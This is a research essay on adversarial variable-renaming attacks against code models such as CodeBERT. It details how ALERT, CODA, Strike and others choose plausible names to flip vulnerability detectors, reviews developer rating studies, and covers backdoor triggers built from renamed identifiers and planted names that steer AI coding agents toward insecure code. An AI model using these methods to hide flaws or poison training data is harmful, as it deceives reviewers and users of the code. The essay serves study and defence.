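In vulnerability detection the behaviour settles much more. A function that writes past the end of a buffer does so under any names. Once a reader knows everything the code does, the names add nothing to the question of whether it has that flaw:

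P(flaw | behaviour, names) = P(flaw | behaviour)

When a model can't fully work out what code does, names may improve its guesses. CodeBERT surely couldn't fully work out the behaviour of Yang and colleagues' C functions. Relying on names may have been its best policy on ordinary code, but a vulnerable function that it passes as safe is still vulnerable. The policy also depends on programmers choosing names honestly, which someone trying to hide a flaw won't do.

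The objection still partly holds when the model sees only a single function. Suppose a function writes a parameter called `password` to a log. If someone renames the parameter to `label`, the leak remains, but no reader could be expected to find it, because nothing inside the function shows that the value is a password. Ordinary bugs raise a related difficulty, because whether code is wrong depends on what its author intended. If the variable is called `smallest`, the `>` in `scan` looks like a mistake, and a reviewer would be right to question it.

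In Shen and colleagues' two-description test, the models could choose correctly without names. Being right 76% of the time when names conflict with the code still doesn't by itself prove that a model trusts names too much. Suppose a reader is 99% sure of the answer from the code and has learned that names point to the right answer 99% of the time. When the two conflict, the odds are 99 to 1 in each direction, so they cancel out and either choice is defensible.

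Warning the model is a better test, because a reader who knows that the names may be false should stop relying on them. Shen and colleagues told models that the variable names might have been altered and instructed them to substitute neutral names before summarizing the code. They also tried adding examples of renamed code with correct answers. Several scores improved, but the best results for GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were still below what those models achieved when the researchers put in the neutral names themselves. Either the models didn't substitute the names properly or the false names still influenced them, so reasonable inference from the names doesn't explain the lower scores.

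The objection is even weaker for output prediction. The function and its input together determine the answer, so missing information can't explain the DeepSeek model's fall from 64% to 52% with borrowed names. That drop is only indirect evidence about security, though, because none of these experiments with false names tested vulnerability detection. The nearest case is still CodeBERT, whose prediction changed when `buffer` was renamed `queue`, a name that is doubtful for that variable but not clearly false.

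## Using language models and embeddings to choose plausible names

ALERT found `queue` on a list of permitted replacements for `buffer` that it had compiled without querying the victim model. Other attacks that aim for natural names also restrict the choice in some way, then search by trying the permitted names on the victim until its answer changes. Yang and colleagues ran MHM's random search on ALERT's lists, and developers rated the resulting names almost as highly as ALERT's own, which showed that the restriction and the search are separable.

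A constraint removes most of the attacker's options. MHM samples 1,500 names for a variable, according to Zhang and colleagues, who published their own attack, RNNS (Representation Nearest Neighbor Search), in 2023. For a function with three variables, that allows up to 1,501³, or about 3.4 billion, versions of the program, counting the option of leaving a variable unchanged. If a constraint left 30 names for each variable, there would be at most 31³, or 29,791, versions.

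### How ALERT compiles its list

Yang and colleagues explain their procedure with the variable `index2dict`. The steps below are theirs, but the candidate names and their numbers are invented.

ALERT first splits the name into the sub-tokens "index", "2" and "dict", the same way CodeBERT does. It then uses CodeBERT to generate alternatives for each position. CodeBERT can do this because it is a masked language model, pre-trained to predict hidden tokens from the code on both sides. It might propose "key", "line" and "id" for the first position, "2", "to" and "_" for the second, and "map", "list" and "file" for the third.

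Next, ALERT recombines the pieces, taking one for each position, to form names such as `key2map`, `line2file` and `idtolist`. The number of combinations grows quickly, since four proposals for each of three positions would make 64. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues generated 60 candidates for each occurrence of a variable.

The remaining steps bring in the old name. ALERT puts a candidate into the program, and the model computes an embedding, a list of numbers, for each of its sub-tokens. These embeddings depend on the surrounding code as well as on the sub-token itself. ALERT joins the three lists end to end, does the same for the original name, and measures how closely the two long lists point in the same direction:

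cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries per sub-token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "index" be (2, 1), "2" be (0, 1) and "dict" be (1, 2), so the original name's vector is (2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2). Let the vector for `key2map` be (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2) and the vector for `line2file` be (0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0).

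- For `key2map`, the products add up to 10, and the similarity is 10 / (√11 × √10), or about 0.95.
- For `line2file`, they add up to 5, and the similarity is 5 / (√11 × √9), or about 0.50.

ALERT would therefore rank `key2map` well above `line2file`. It keeps the 30 candidates with the highest similarity and discards the other 30.

A variable usually occurs more than once, so ALERT repeats the procedure at every occurrence and merges the resulting lists. It then removes duplicates, reserved words and illegal names. Merging favors the attacker because a name that fits one occurrence enters the list even if the model would never have generated it at the others. A variable with five occurrences could have up to 150 candidates before duplicates are removed. In `buffer_empty`, for example, a replacement for `buffer` could come from the parameter list, where `buffer` follows the type `Buffer`,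 or from the body, where it precedes `offset`.

### Fit with the context and closeness to the old name

The prediction step favours names that fit the surrounding code. The usual measure of fit for a whole text is cross-entropy, the average surprise of a language model at each token:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | context)

N is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ | context) is the probability the model gives the i-th token. For a left-to-right model, the context is everything before the token. A masked model also uses what comes after, so one would hide each token in turn. With base-2 logarithms, H is in bits and perplexity is 2 to the power of H.

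The line `if v > largest:` from the `scan` function has five tokens. Suppose a model gives the name a probability of 1/4 if it is `largest`, 1/8 if it is `smallest` and 1/64 if it is `x7`, and gives the other four tokens the same probabilities in all three cases.

| Name | Surprise at each token, in bits | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `largest` | 2, 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| `smallest` | 2, 1, 1, 3, 0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
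| `x7` | 2, 1, 1, 6, 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

On these numbers, the false name is only slightly more surprising than the true one, while the uninformative name stands out. In longer programs, averaging makes an odd name harder to detect. Replacing `largest` with `x7` adds four bits at each mention, but in a function of 200 tokens, each mention raises the cross-entropy by only 0.02 bits per token. The surprise at the name itself is therefore a better way to find a single odd name than the average for the file.

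ALERT needs only the model's ranking of tokens at one position, so it doesn't compute cross-entropy for the program. The ranking is the same whether tokens are sorted by probability or by surprise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a token can fit well there and still be unrelated to the old name, so they added the similarity step. If the variable is called `total`, the model's candidates may well include `i`, which is common in code. Comparing embeddings should move `i` down the list and `sum` up.

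Using similarity without prediction would have the opposite weakness, because a name can be similar to the old one in general but wrong for its place in the code, as `Totals` would be for a single Java integer. Combining the two steps makes sense because each removes some names that the other would let through. But both rely on the same model, so the model's errors can affect both.

### Why implausible names still get through

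The recombination step can produce non-words because the model predicts each sub-token separately and the procedure doesn't check that the pieces belong together. The change from `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` is consistent with this, since the new name has a familiar beginning and an ending that fits some other word.

The similarity score won't reliably filter out these names because every piece kept from the original name raises it. Using the invented vectors for `index2dict` again, suppose a candidate keeps "index" and "2" but ends in a piece with the vector (2, −1), which is at right angles to "dict". The last piece contributes nothing, but the whole name still scores 6/11, or about 0.55. That is higher than the score for `line2file`, which consists of three real components and looks like a name a programmer would write.

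Joining the vectors end to end also means that the new name must have as many sub-tokens as the old one. A single ordinary word might be the best replacement for `index2dict`, but ALERT can't propose it unless the tokenizer splits it into three sub-tokens.

Opposites such as `smallest` and `largest` are a more serious problem because they can pass both steps and produce a misleading name, not just an ugly one. ALERT may make this worse by comparing the two names inside the same program. Each embedding reflects the surrounding code, so the code that the two versions share tends to make the embeddings more similar.

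ALERT seems to keep variable names at roughly their original length, although one would expect short names to fill many of the candidate lists. Common short strings are often single items in the model's vocabulary, and a name like `i` or `n` fits almost anywhere. Zhang and colleagues measured the names that ALERT used against 18 victim models. In Python competition programs, with a victim based on CodeBERT, the variables that ALERT changed averaged 1.8 characters and their replacements 2.3. In the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, where programmers had written longer names, the averages were 4.9 and 5.1. The average change was under 1.5 characters in 15 of the 18 cases. It exceeded four characters in the other three, all of which involved competition programs.

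But a similarity score has little to preserve when the original names are single letters. Zhang and colleagues print a short Java program that reads two integers, `a` and `b`, and counts how many times it must add `a` and subtract 1 to get from 1 to at least `b`. ALERT fooled the victim model by renaming them `MATRIX` and `DAYS`. Programmers use both English words, so the names would pass any test for non-words. But Java programmers use all-capital names for constants, a matrix is a grid of numbers rather than one number, and the program has nothing to do with days. On the same program, RNNS changed `b` to `h`. The example comes from a paper that presents a rival attack, so it doesn't establish how often ALERT picks such names, but it does show that ALERT's two steps don't exclude them.

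In ALERT, Yang and colleagues take candidate names from the same pre-trained model that the victim was fine-tuned from, either CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT. ALERT is a black-box attack, meaning that it uses only the victim's outputs, but in this form the attacker also has to know or guess which pre-trained model the victim is based on.

The direction of the relationship's effect on the results is less clear. If the two models treat the same names as interchangeable, the names that ALERT ranks highest might be the ones least likely to change the victim's output. But fine-tuning might have made some of those names matter more to the victim. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to compare names so that RNNS would not depend on the victim. However, they trained it on CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code also used to pre-train CodeBERT, so the two models are only partly independent.

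### Hard limits, rankings and penalties

How strictly a measure constrains an attack depends on how the attack uses the score. Suppose an attack has three candidate names for a variable. The numbers below, again invented, give each candidate's similarity to the old name and the victim's confidence in the right answer, out of two labels, after the renaming.

| Candidate | Similarity to the old name | Victim's confidence in the right answer |
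|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Only C changes the victim's answer, because only C takes its confidence below 0.50.

A hard limit rejects every name that fails a fixed test. If the similarity must be above 0.85, the limit rejects C and the attack fails.

A ranking orders the names and usually keeps a fixed number from the top, so C would be kept if that number were three but not if it were two. C's position also depends on the other candidates, and without A and B it would rank first. ALERT selects names this way, keeping 30 of 60 candidates, so it discards 30 names even when all 60 are good. It also keeps 30 when all are bad, which may be how `MATRIX` came to replace a variable called `a`.

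A penalty excludes no names but gives implausible ones a worse score. The attack might minimise the victim's confidence plus a weight times (1 − similarity). With a weight of 0.5, the totals for A, B and C are about 0.83, 0.66 and 0.55, so C has the lowest total and the attack succeeds. With a weight of 2, they are 0.90, 0.84 and 1.00, so B does and the attack fails. Someone has to choose the weight, and no weight rules out a very unnatural name that lowers the victim's confidence enough.

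Of the three, only a hard limit guarantees that every name meets a minimum score on the chosen measure. If `smallest` has a similarity of 0.9 to `largest`, a limit of 0.85 allows the replacement even though the words have opposite meanings.

### What other attacks constrain

The attacks in the table take names from different sources and filter them in different ways. None of them uses the cross-entropy of the rewritten program to test naturalness.

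| Attack | Source of new names | What it compares | Type of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | A masked model's predictions for each sub-token | New and old names, in context | Ranking: top 30 of 60 |
| RNNS | Variables in public code | Name vectors and name lengths | Hard limits, then a ranking |
| CODA | Programs from the class the victim thinks second most likely | Name vectors | Ranking with no cut-off |
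| CodeAttack | CodeBERT's top 50 predictions for a token | Kind of token, amount of change, similarity of whole programs | Hard limits |
| MIST | CodeT5's top 40 predictions for a whole name | Name vectors and edit distance | Objectives that compete with attack strength, much like penalties |
| Strike | Programs unlike the one under attack | Name vectors | Ranking: top 30 |

Nearly all of these methods use similarity to the old name to some extent. ACCENT, an attack on code summarization, chooses replacements based on their similarity to the original identifier.

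RNNS, CODA and Strike avoid recombination by collecting complete names that programmers have used. This removes most non-words, but not all, because real code contains typos such as `targetSting`. None of the three uses a language model to check whether a name fits the surrounding code, so they rely on similarity alone to choose plausible names, which ALERT does in two steps.

RNNS has the strictest limits of the three. Besides limiting length, it requires a cosine similarity above 0.85 between the new name and the original. Among the names that pass, RNNS tries the 60 nearest to a target, which at first is the original name. After each round, it moves the target by starting from the most damaging name so far and going a little further in the direction that recent successes have taken through the vector space. The ranking therefore does more to strengthen the attack than to keep names plausible.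 The two limits keep names from drifting too far because they are always measured against the original name, however far the target has moved. Removing the limits made the attack more successful.

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) introduces CODA, which starts from the label to which the victim model assigns the second-highest probability. CODA samples 256 training programs that have this label and that the model classifies correctly, then keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack, ignoring names in the comparison. It then makes the program's structure more like theirs, for example by turning `for` loops into equivalent `while` loops, and finally replaces the program's variable names with names from those programs.

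In Tian and colleagues' illustration, CODA attacks a sorting function by renaming its parameters from `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, which come from a function that checks whether a number is a palindrome. After CODA changed the loops and names, CodeBERT labelled the sorting function "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence. A programmer would accept both names, and `len` arguably describes the length of an array better than `n` did, but CODA chose them because they are typical of a different kind of program. Vulnerability detection has only two labels, so a vulnerable function would receive names from functions labelled safe.

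CODA constrains names through the order in which it tries them. It pairs each name in the program with each borrowed name, sorts the pairs from most to least similar by cosine similarity, and applies them one after another, checking the victim model's output each time. Tian and colleagues set no minimum similarity, so the attack continues until it succeeds or runs out of pairs. It uses only the closest names when the model is easily fooled, but reaches the least similar ones on the programs that resist longest, so naturalness is likely to be worst in those programs.

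Strike, the attack described in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, instead takes candidate names from dissimilar programs, on the reasoning that these names will be more disruptive. After a large language model has altered the program's structure, Strike samples 256 other programs and keeps the 32 least similar. For each identifier, it then retains the 30 names from this pool whose vectors are most similar to the identifier's. Even these names may be far from the identifier if the pool contains no close matches.

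CODA and Strike both compute their name vectors with FastText, a tool that builds a word's vector partly from the character sequences inside it. Names therefore tend to score as similar if they share letters or occur in similar contexts. Tian and colleagues call this semantic similarity, while the paper on Strike calls it lexical similarity. Each label describes part of what the tool measures. Taken at face value, the labels imply that one attack preserves meaning and the other preserves spelling, but both use the same kind of score.

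The other two attacks in the table again use predicted names. *CodeAttack* hides an influential token and takes CodeBERT's 50 best predictions for it. These predictions may not be meaningful pieces of code, so the attack runs each one through a second tokenizer designed for programs. A replacement must belong to the same class as the original, such as identifier or keyword, and may have at most one more or one fewer operator. The attack may change no more than 40% of the tokens, and the cosine similarity between the old and new programs must stay above 0.5.

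These limits are mandatory, but they rule out few variable names. Almost any name counts as an identifier and so passes the class test, and a single renaming barely changes the vector for a whole program. In the tests of Strike, average similarity between original and rewritten programs was at least 93% for every attack on every task, even for attacks that changed the structure. Those tests used a different set-up, but they suggest that a threshold of 0.5 would rarely exclude anything. Wen and colleagues make better use of whole-program vectors by ranking candidate names by how similar the program remains after each change, which at least identifies the best of the available names.

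Besides renaming, CodeAttack can insert or delete an operator, and its published algorithm replaces one position at a time instead of every mention of a variable. Three annotators who checked a sample of its output judged only 60% of the Java programs to be syntactically correct. A program that no longer compiles isn't strictly an adversarial example, even if its names are natural.

*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MIST, which was built to train a detector of AI-written code to withstand small edits. One such edit, renaming a loop counter from `j` to `n`, had made an earlier detector 99.95% confident that a person wrote the code. MIST hides every mention of a variable at once, so the old name can't influence the prediction. CodeT5 then proposes complete names for the gap, which avoids ALERT's recombination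 problem. MIST picks one of the top 40 proposals at random, with equal probability.

MIST accounts for plausibility afterwards, when it selects which rewritten programs to develop further. It scores each program on three quantities, which it minimizes: the victim's confidence in the right answer, the semantic distance and the edit distance. Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the old and new names, summed over all identifiers. Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the old program into the new one.

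A name with the opposite meaning can be fewer edits away than a synonym. Changing `largest` to `smallest` takes four edits, while changing it to `maximum` takes six. Because the variable occurs four times in `scan`, the false name requires about 16 edits in total and the true one about 24. Counting every occurrence also means that giving a bad name to a variable that occurs twice takes fewer edits than giving a good name to one that occurs twenty times.

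MIST compares programs on three separate scores, so it needs no weights to combine them. It prefers one program to another outright only if the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose, hypothetically, that one version of a program leaves the victim's confidence at 40%, with a semantic distance of 0.2 and an edit distance of 4, and another leaves it at 10%, with distances of 0.9 and 30. Neither is better on all three scores, so MIST can keep both, including the second, which has implausible names. When Yin and colleagues assembled their training data, they took the first version that fooled the detector, even if it wasn't the most natural one that did.

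## How developers rated renamed code

An attack tool can check that a name is predictable or similar to the old one, but passing those checks doesn't show that programmers would accept it. Several research teams have therefore shown rewritten programs to developers and asked for ratings. Developers clearly prefer the names from attacks that restrict which names they can use. The ratings are much weaker evidence of whether a reviewer would catch the change, because the raters usually knew exactly where to look.

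### Four programmers and 100 C functions

Yang and colleagues compared three attacks: ALERT, the original MHM, and a version of MHM that searched at random but took its names from ALERT's candidate lists. The programs were C functions from the FFmpeg and QEMU data. A function was eligible only if it had at most 200 tokens, all three attacks had succeeded on it, and all three had renamed at least one variable in common. Yang and colleagues drew 100 of the 196 eligible functions.

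Four programmers rated the rewrites. None was an author of the paper, and each had a computer science degree and at least four years of experience. They saw the original function beside a rewritten one, with the changed variables highlighted, and didn't know which attack had produced the rewrite. They rated their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

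ALERT's names averaged 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5. For the original MHM, the paper gives an average of 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results, and doesn't explain the difference. ALERT's lead is therefore either 1.8 or 2.1 points, which is large for this scale, and all four raters rated ALERT higher.

Random search over ALERT's candidate names scored only slightly lower than ALERT, so most of the improvement came from the list of permitted names. The rest may come from ALERT's search method, which renamed a smaller share of the variables than random search, leaving readers less to object to.

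If developers in general had no preference between ALERT and MHM, all four raters would still favor ALERT one time in 16. The size of the gap makes luck an unlikely explanation, but four raters are too few to show how much developers differ. Yang and colleagues used a sample-size calculator to choose the number of functions, which addresses the uncertainty from using 100 functions instead of all 196, but not the uncertainty from having only four raters.

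### The same attack, half a point higher

Tian and colleagues copied this design to test CODA, the attack that borrows names from programs with a different label. They took ten programs for each of 15 combinations of task and victim model and paired each program with one rewrite from each of three attacks, which made 450 pairs. Four programmers with at least five years of experience saw the changes highlighted and gave each pair a single score from 1 to 5 that covered both how natural the changes were in context and how well the new identifiers preserved the original meaning.

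CODA and ALERT both averaged about 4.5, and a third attack, CARROT, averaged 2.94. CARROT renames identifiers too, but it can also insert dead code, which doesn't affect the program's output. CODA rewrites loops and other structures as well as names. The scores therefore cover whole rewrites and don't show how much of CARROT's low score was due to its names.

ALERT averaged 4.5 here, about half a point higher than its 3.95 in Yang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different raters, tasks and programming languages, and they compared ALERT with different attacks. Comparison with a weaker attack doesn't explain the rise, because MHM, used in the first study, scored even lower than CARROT, used here. Whatever the cause, these averages are not fixed properties of an attack, so scores are safe to compare only within one study.

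Even the ranking of attacks may not hold across studies. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, which introduced the attack Strike in September 2026, had the largest panel. Twelve programmers, each with at least a master's degree and more than five years of experience, rated all 330 pairs of original and rewritten programs. They gave CODA lower scores than the other attacks, including ALERT. The paper suggests that CODA inserts blocks of code from other programs, which disrupts the flow and indentation. But Tian and colleagues describe CODA as converting the program's own structures into equivalent ones, without inserting borrowed blocks, so it's unclear what the raters disliked.

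The Strike study improved on the earlier ones by collecting two scores. Raters scored contextual naturalness, meaning whether the changes looked like a developer's work and fitted their surroundings, and similarity to the original in overall structure and plausibility. The two scores overlap, since both involve plausibility, and neither requires the rater to decide whether a name describes its variable correctly.

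### Ten developers and the two criteria

Le-Cong and colleagues asked ten developers to rate rewritten code on readability and convention, the criteria from their interviews. The rewrites came from applying 18 mechanical rules to buggy Java methods, and no victim model guided the choice of names. Two of the rules renamed variables. One shortened a name to its first letter, and the other replaced it with one that CodeBERT proposed.

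The developers had between one and seven years of experience, and four of them had only one. Five of the ten developers rated each rewrite. They saw the old and new code with the differences marked, a short explanation of the rule, and the surrounding method, file and project. They answered two questions, "Does the code transformation reduce code readability?" and "Does the code transformation break the coding conventions?", each on a four-point scale from disagree to agree. If a developer agreed even weakly on either question, Le-Cong and colleagues counted that as a vote for "unnatural".

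Under this strict rule, someone who thinks `d` is a normal name but slightly harder to read than `data` counts as voting that the change is unnatural.

The results cover 1,098 rewrites, although the paper's abstract says 1,178. The counts for each category in one of its tables also add up to 1,178, while the total printed beside them is 1,098. Of these rewrites, 854 changed names:

| Verdict on naming changes | Votes needed | Rewrites | Share |
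|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 4 of 5 for natural | 521 | 61.0% |
| Unnatural | At least 4 of 5 for unnatural | 136 | 15.9% |
| Disputed | 3 to 2 either way | 197 | 23.1% |

The developers judged 15.9% of naming changes unnatural, compared with more than 60% of changes to whole statements, such as swapping the two halves of an `if`. The 15.9% leaves out disputed changes, most of which leaned toward unnatural. Across all kinds of rewrite, 227 of the 243 disputed changes leaned that way, so at most 16 of the 197 disputed naming changes can have leaned toward natural. If a simple majority had been enough, between 37% and 39% of naming changes would have counted as unnatural.

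This survey included an actual change from `v` to `V`, which CodeBERT suggested for a Java method that computes a greatest common divisor. Le-Cong and colleagues cite it as a suggestion that breaks convention.

These percentages don't apply directly to attacks. They combine ratings of CodeBERT's suggestions and single-letter names, and nobody selected the names for their effect on a model. An attack uses the permitted name that most degrades the model's performance, which may not be typical.

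### How far the raters agreed

Raters can agree by luck. If most rewrites get the verdict "natural", two people who vote at random in the same proportions will often match. Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that gave the same verdict on the same rewrite, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance.

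Le-Cong and colleagues report a kappa of 0.32 over all rewrites, and their published counts are enough to reproduce it. Five raters form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, six agree when it is 4 to 1, and four agree when it is 3 to 2.

| Votes for natural, out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites | 320 | 321 | 16 | 227 | 172 | 42 |

- The raters were unanimous on 362 rewrites, split 4 to 1 on 493 and split 3 to 2 on 243. P is therefore (362 × 1 + 493 × 0.6 + 243 × 0.4) / 1,098, or 0.688.
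- Of the 5,490 votes, 64.8% were for natural and 35.2% for unnatural. Pₑ is 0.648² + 0.352², or 0.544.
- Kappa is (0.688 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544), or 0.32.

Two developers judging the same rewrite disagreed 31% of the time, compared with the 46% expected from random voting. Le-Cong and colleagues call this fair agreement and consider it acceptable for such a subjective question.

One developer's judgment of one rewrite is weak evidence, but an average across developers is more reliable. If we treat kappa as a rough correlation between raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a five-person average a reliability of 5 × 0.32 / (1 + 4 × 0.32), or about 0.70. The overall share of natural names is stronger evidence still because it pools hundreds of rewrites, but pooling doesn't remove the bias from recruiting unusually strict or lenient people.

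Raters may have differed in strictness. Only 16 votes were 3 to 2 for natural, although 4-to-1 votes for natural and 3-to-2 votes against were both common. Random hesitation would have produced many more 3-to-2 votes for natural. Perhaps the same few raters objected to a whole type of rewrite, such as single-letter names, while the others accepted it.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues give an agreement figure. The Strike study reports 0.679 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.667 is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. The 0.679 isn't comparable with Le-Cong and colleagues' 0.32 because the scales and the rewrites differ. Raters agree more easily when a sample contains obvious changes as well as subtle ones.

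### What an average of 3.95 could mean

Yang and colleagues' raters had to combine naturalness and meaning in one score, which people can reasonably do in different ways. Two raters could agree that a name is entirely natural but has lost the old meaning, yet give it different scores. One might read "and" as requiring both qualities and give it 1, while the other might average the two and give it 3. GPT-4's lower scores for ALERT's names in Mu and colleagues' study, which six annotators checked, have the same weakness.

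The average also doesn't show how much the ratings varied. Raters could produce 3.95 by giving nearly every name a 4, or by giving 74% of the names a 5 and the rest a 1. The difference would matter a great deal to an attacker, because in the second case a reviewer would have good reason to stop at a quarter of the programs.

The choice of programs affects the scores too. Yang and colleagues sensibly used functions on which all three attacks had succeeded, so that each rater could compare the attacks on the same code. But such functions are probably easier to attack. ALERT renames one variable at a time and stops as soon as the model errs, so harder functions end up with more new names, and their ratings might well be lower. The limit of 200 tokens could instead lower the scores, because a reader can check a name against an entire short function and is more likely to find fault with it.

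Another concern with Le-Cong and colleagues' survey is how quickly developers answered. They spent about 15 seconds on average on a naming change and slightly longer on more complex kinds of rewrite. Le-Cong and colleagues treat this difference as a sign that developers weren't answering arbitrarily. But while 15 seconds is enough to see that `V` breaks a Java convention, it is hardly enough to work out that a variable called `smallest` holds the largest value.

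### Nobody rated the original names

Raters in both Yang and colleagues' and Tian and colleagues' studies saw the original code but never scored it, so ALERT's 3.95 is hard to interpret. Programmers choose plenty of poor names, and a strict rater might give real code an average of 4.1, which would make ALERT's names almost as good. If real names averaged 4.9, ALERT's would be noticeably worse.

Having people rate unaltered code alongside altered code is a practical control. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes how the developers of ReCode, a benchmark that tests whether code-writing models cope with small changes to their prompts, used human annotators to check those changes. Five annotators rated a mixed set of 300 altered and unaltered Python problems, scoring each as not natural (0), possible but rare (0.5) or natural (1). Altered problems scored 14% lower on average, mainly because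 of changes that imitate typing errors. In a separate task, the annotators saw the two versions of a problem together and judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.

ReCode alters much more than variable names, so the 14% can't replace the missing figure for ALERT. The same design would easily work there, though. Raters would see one program at a time, without highlighting, and the experimenter would compare the average rating of renamed programs with that of untouched ones.

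### Rating a name and noticing it

Highlighting a changed variable spares raters the hardest part of a reviewer's job, which is to question a name like `queue` in the first place, among dozens of others and while looking for something else. Raters only have to decide whether the highlighted name is acceptable.

Raters and code reviewers can react differently to the same name. A busy reviewer may overlook `x7`, which a rater would mark down, and a reviewer who knows the project may object to a name that a rater accepted after a quick look. Highlighting the renamed variables is fairly realistic only when an attacker edits an existing file, because review tools also mark changed lines.

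Researchers sometimes assume, without testing it, that programmers will overlook changes in code they rate as natural. *NatGVD* (2025), which presents an attack that restructures code to fool vulnerability detectors, reports asking ten people whether examples of its rewrites seemed natural. All ten said yes, although four would not have written two of the styles themselves. The paper concludes that experienced programmers would overlook abnormalities in the attack's code. They may, but these participants were shown the examples specifically to judge them.

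*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) comes closest to testing whether developers notice renamed variables. In a backdoor attack, someone plants altered examples in a model's training data so that the model later responds to a hidden trigger. The paper introduces AFRAIDOOR, which builds its triggers by renaming identifiers. Three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, searched samples of training data for poisoned examples. They knew about data poisoning but not what the triggers looked like.

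Participants found an average of 4.45% of the poisoned examples from AFRAIDOOR, compared with 100% and 88.89% for two simpler attacks that insert extra code. They spent about two hours on AFRAIDOOR's sample, compared with 44 and 67 minutes on the others. Nearly all the examples they flagged in AFRAIDOOR's sample seem to have been clean. One engineer said, "Eventually I tend to label those with messy code as the poisoned ones."

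This is good evidence that people can miss machine-chosen names even when they are looking for tampering, but weaker evidence about code review. The same engineer caught one of the simpler attacks when he recognized an exception-handling statement, then used his editor to search for the other copies. That strategy depends on having hundreds of examples with a repeated pattern. A reviewer has a single patch, but can read it more carefully and may know the project.

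What people already know about attacks also seems to affect how well they spot them. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), 25 of 100 code snippets contained a trigger, and the participants had learned about backdoors in either image models or language models. Those who had learned about language models were slightly better at finding the triggers. For the paper's own attack, both groups had low agreement scores, 0.218 and 0.182. The three graduate students who looked for poisoned prompts in *SABER* (2024) had also heard about poisoning beforehand.

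There seems to be no published experiment that showed reviewers adversarial variable names without warning them, though one may exist outside the literature on attacks. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that plants misleading variable names so that an AI coding agent will later write insecure code, but it tested detection with seven automated tools instead of people. None of the tools reported the targeted flaws in any of 67 pairs of altered and original programs, as one would expect, because the altered programs didn't yet contain the flaws. The tools that use language models do read names, but their task was to find existing vulnerabilities, and a human reviewer with the same task might ignore the names too.

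### An experiment that would measure detection

A suitable experiment would give professional developers an ordinary review task, such as deciding whether to accept a patch and listing any problems, without mentioning names or attacks. They would agree beforehand to take part without learning the study's full purpose until the end.

Each program would have four versions: the original, one with a variable renamed by another developer, one with a name from an attack such as ALERT, and one with a plausible but false name. Each reviewer would see only one version of a given program. The version renamed by a developer serves as a control, because reviewers may object to any unfamiliar name. Reviewers would see some programs as new files and others as changes to existing files, because only changes show the old name.

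The main outcome would be how often reviewers questioned the name without prompting. The useful figure is a difference:

extra detection = share who question the attack's name − share who question the original name

If reviewers question 30% of the attack's names and 25% of the originals, the attack has raised the rate of complaints by only five percentage points. The experimenter should also record whether reviewers reject the patch and whether they suspect tampering, because a reviewer can ask for a better name without suspecting tampering. In programs that contain a vulnerability, the experimenter could test whether reviewers find it less often when the code uses the attack's names.

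After the review, the experimenter could reveal that some programs had a renamed variable and ask the reviewer to pick it out. With five variables to choose from, guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If reviewers scored well but had made few spontaneous comments, that would mean they can recognize such names but don't normally look for them. Warning a second group at the start would show how much a warning helps and how many false alarms it causes.

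The experiment would have to be far larger than the rating studies. Distinguishing a 30% rate of comments from a 20% rate, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting that difference, requires about 290 independent reviews of each version. It would also need many reviewers, because someone who has just seen `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in place of `buffer` will probably read the next patch with more suspicion. Each person should therefore see only one or two altered programs among several unaltered ones.

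## Whether automatic measures agree with developers

Asking developers is slow. The survey by Le-Cong and colleagues took about 60 hours of work and cost around $800 for 1,098 rewrites, while an attack may try hundreds of names on a single program. Attack tools therefore use automatic scores, and many papers also use them to judge the results. These scores vary widely in how well they match developers' opinions, and some of the most common ones hardly match at all.

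### Related names and interchangeable names

*IdBench* (Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel, 2019) asked 500 developers about pairs of names from JavaScript code. It distinguished relatedness from similarity, which people often confuse. Two names are related if they are associated in any way, even as opposites. They are similar if one could replace the other without changing the meaning. An attacker who wants a renamed variable to keep its old meaning needs a similar name.

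The 300 pairs came from names that occur more than 50 times in a collection of 50,000 files. Nearly all random pairs would have been unrelated, so Wainakh and colleagues used two embeddings to choose pairs across the range of similarity, then added some random pairs and some hand-picked synonyms. Each developer saw 18 pairs and rated, on five-point scales, how related the names were and whether either could substitute for the other. In a second survey, developers saw five lines of code with a name blanked out and chose which of two names fitted better. If they picked both names equally often, the pair counted as similar in context.

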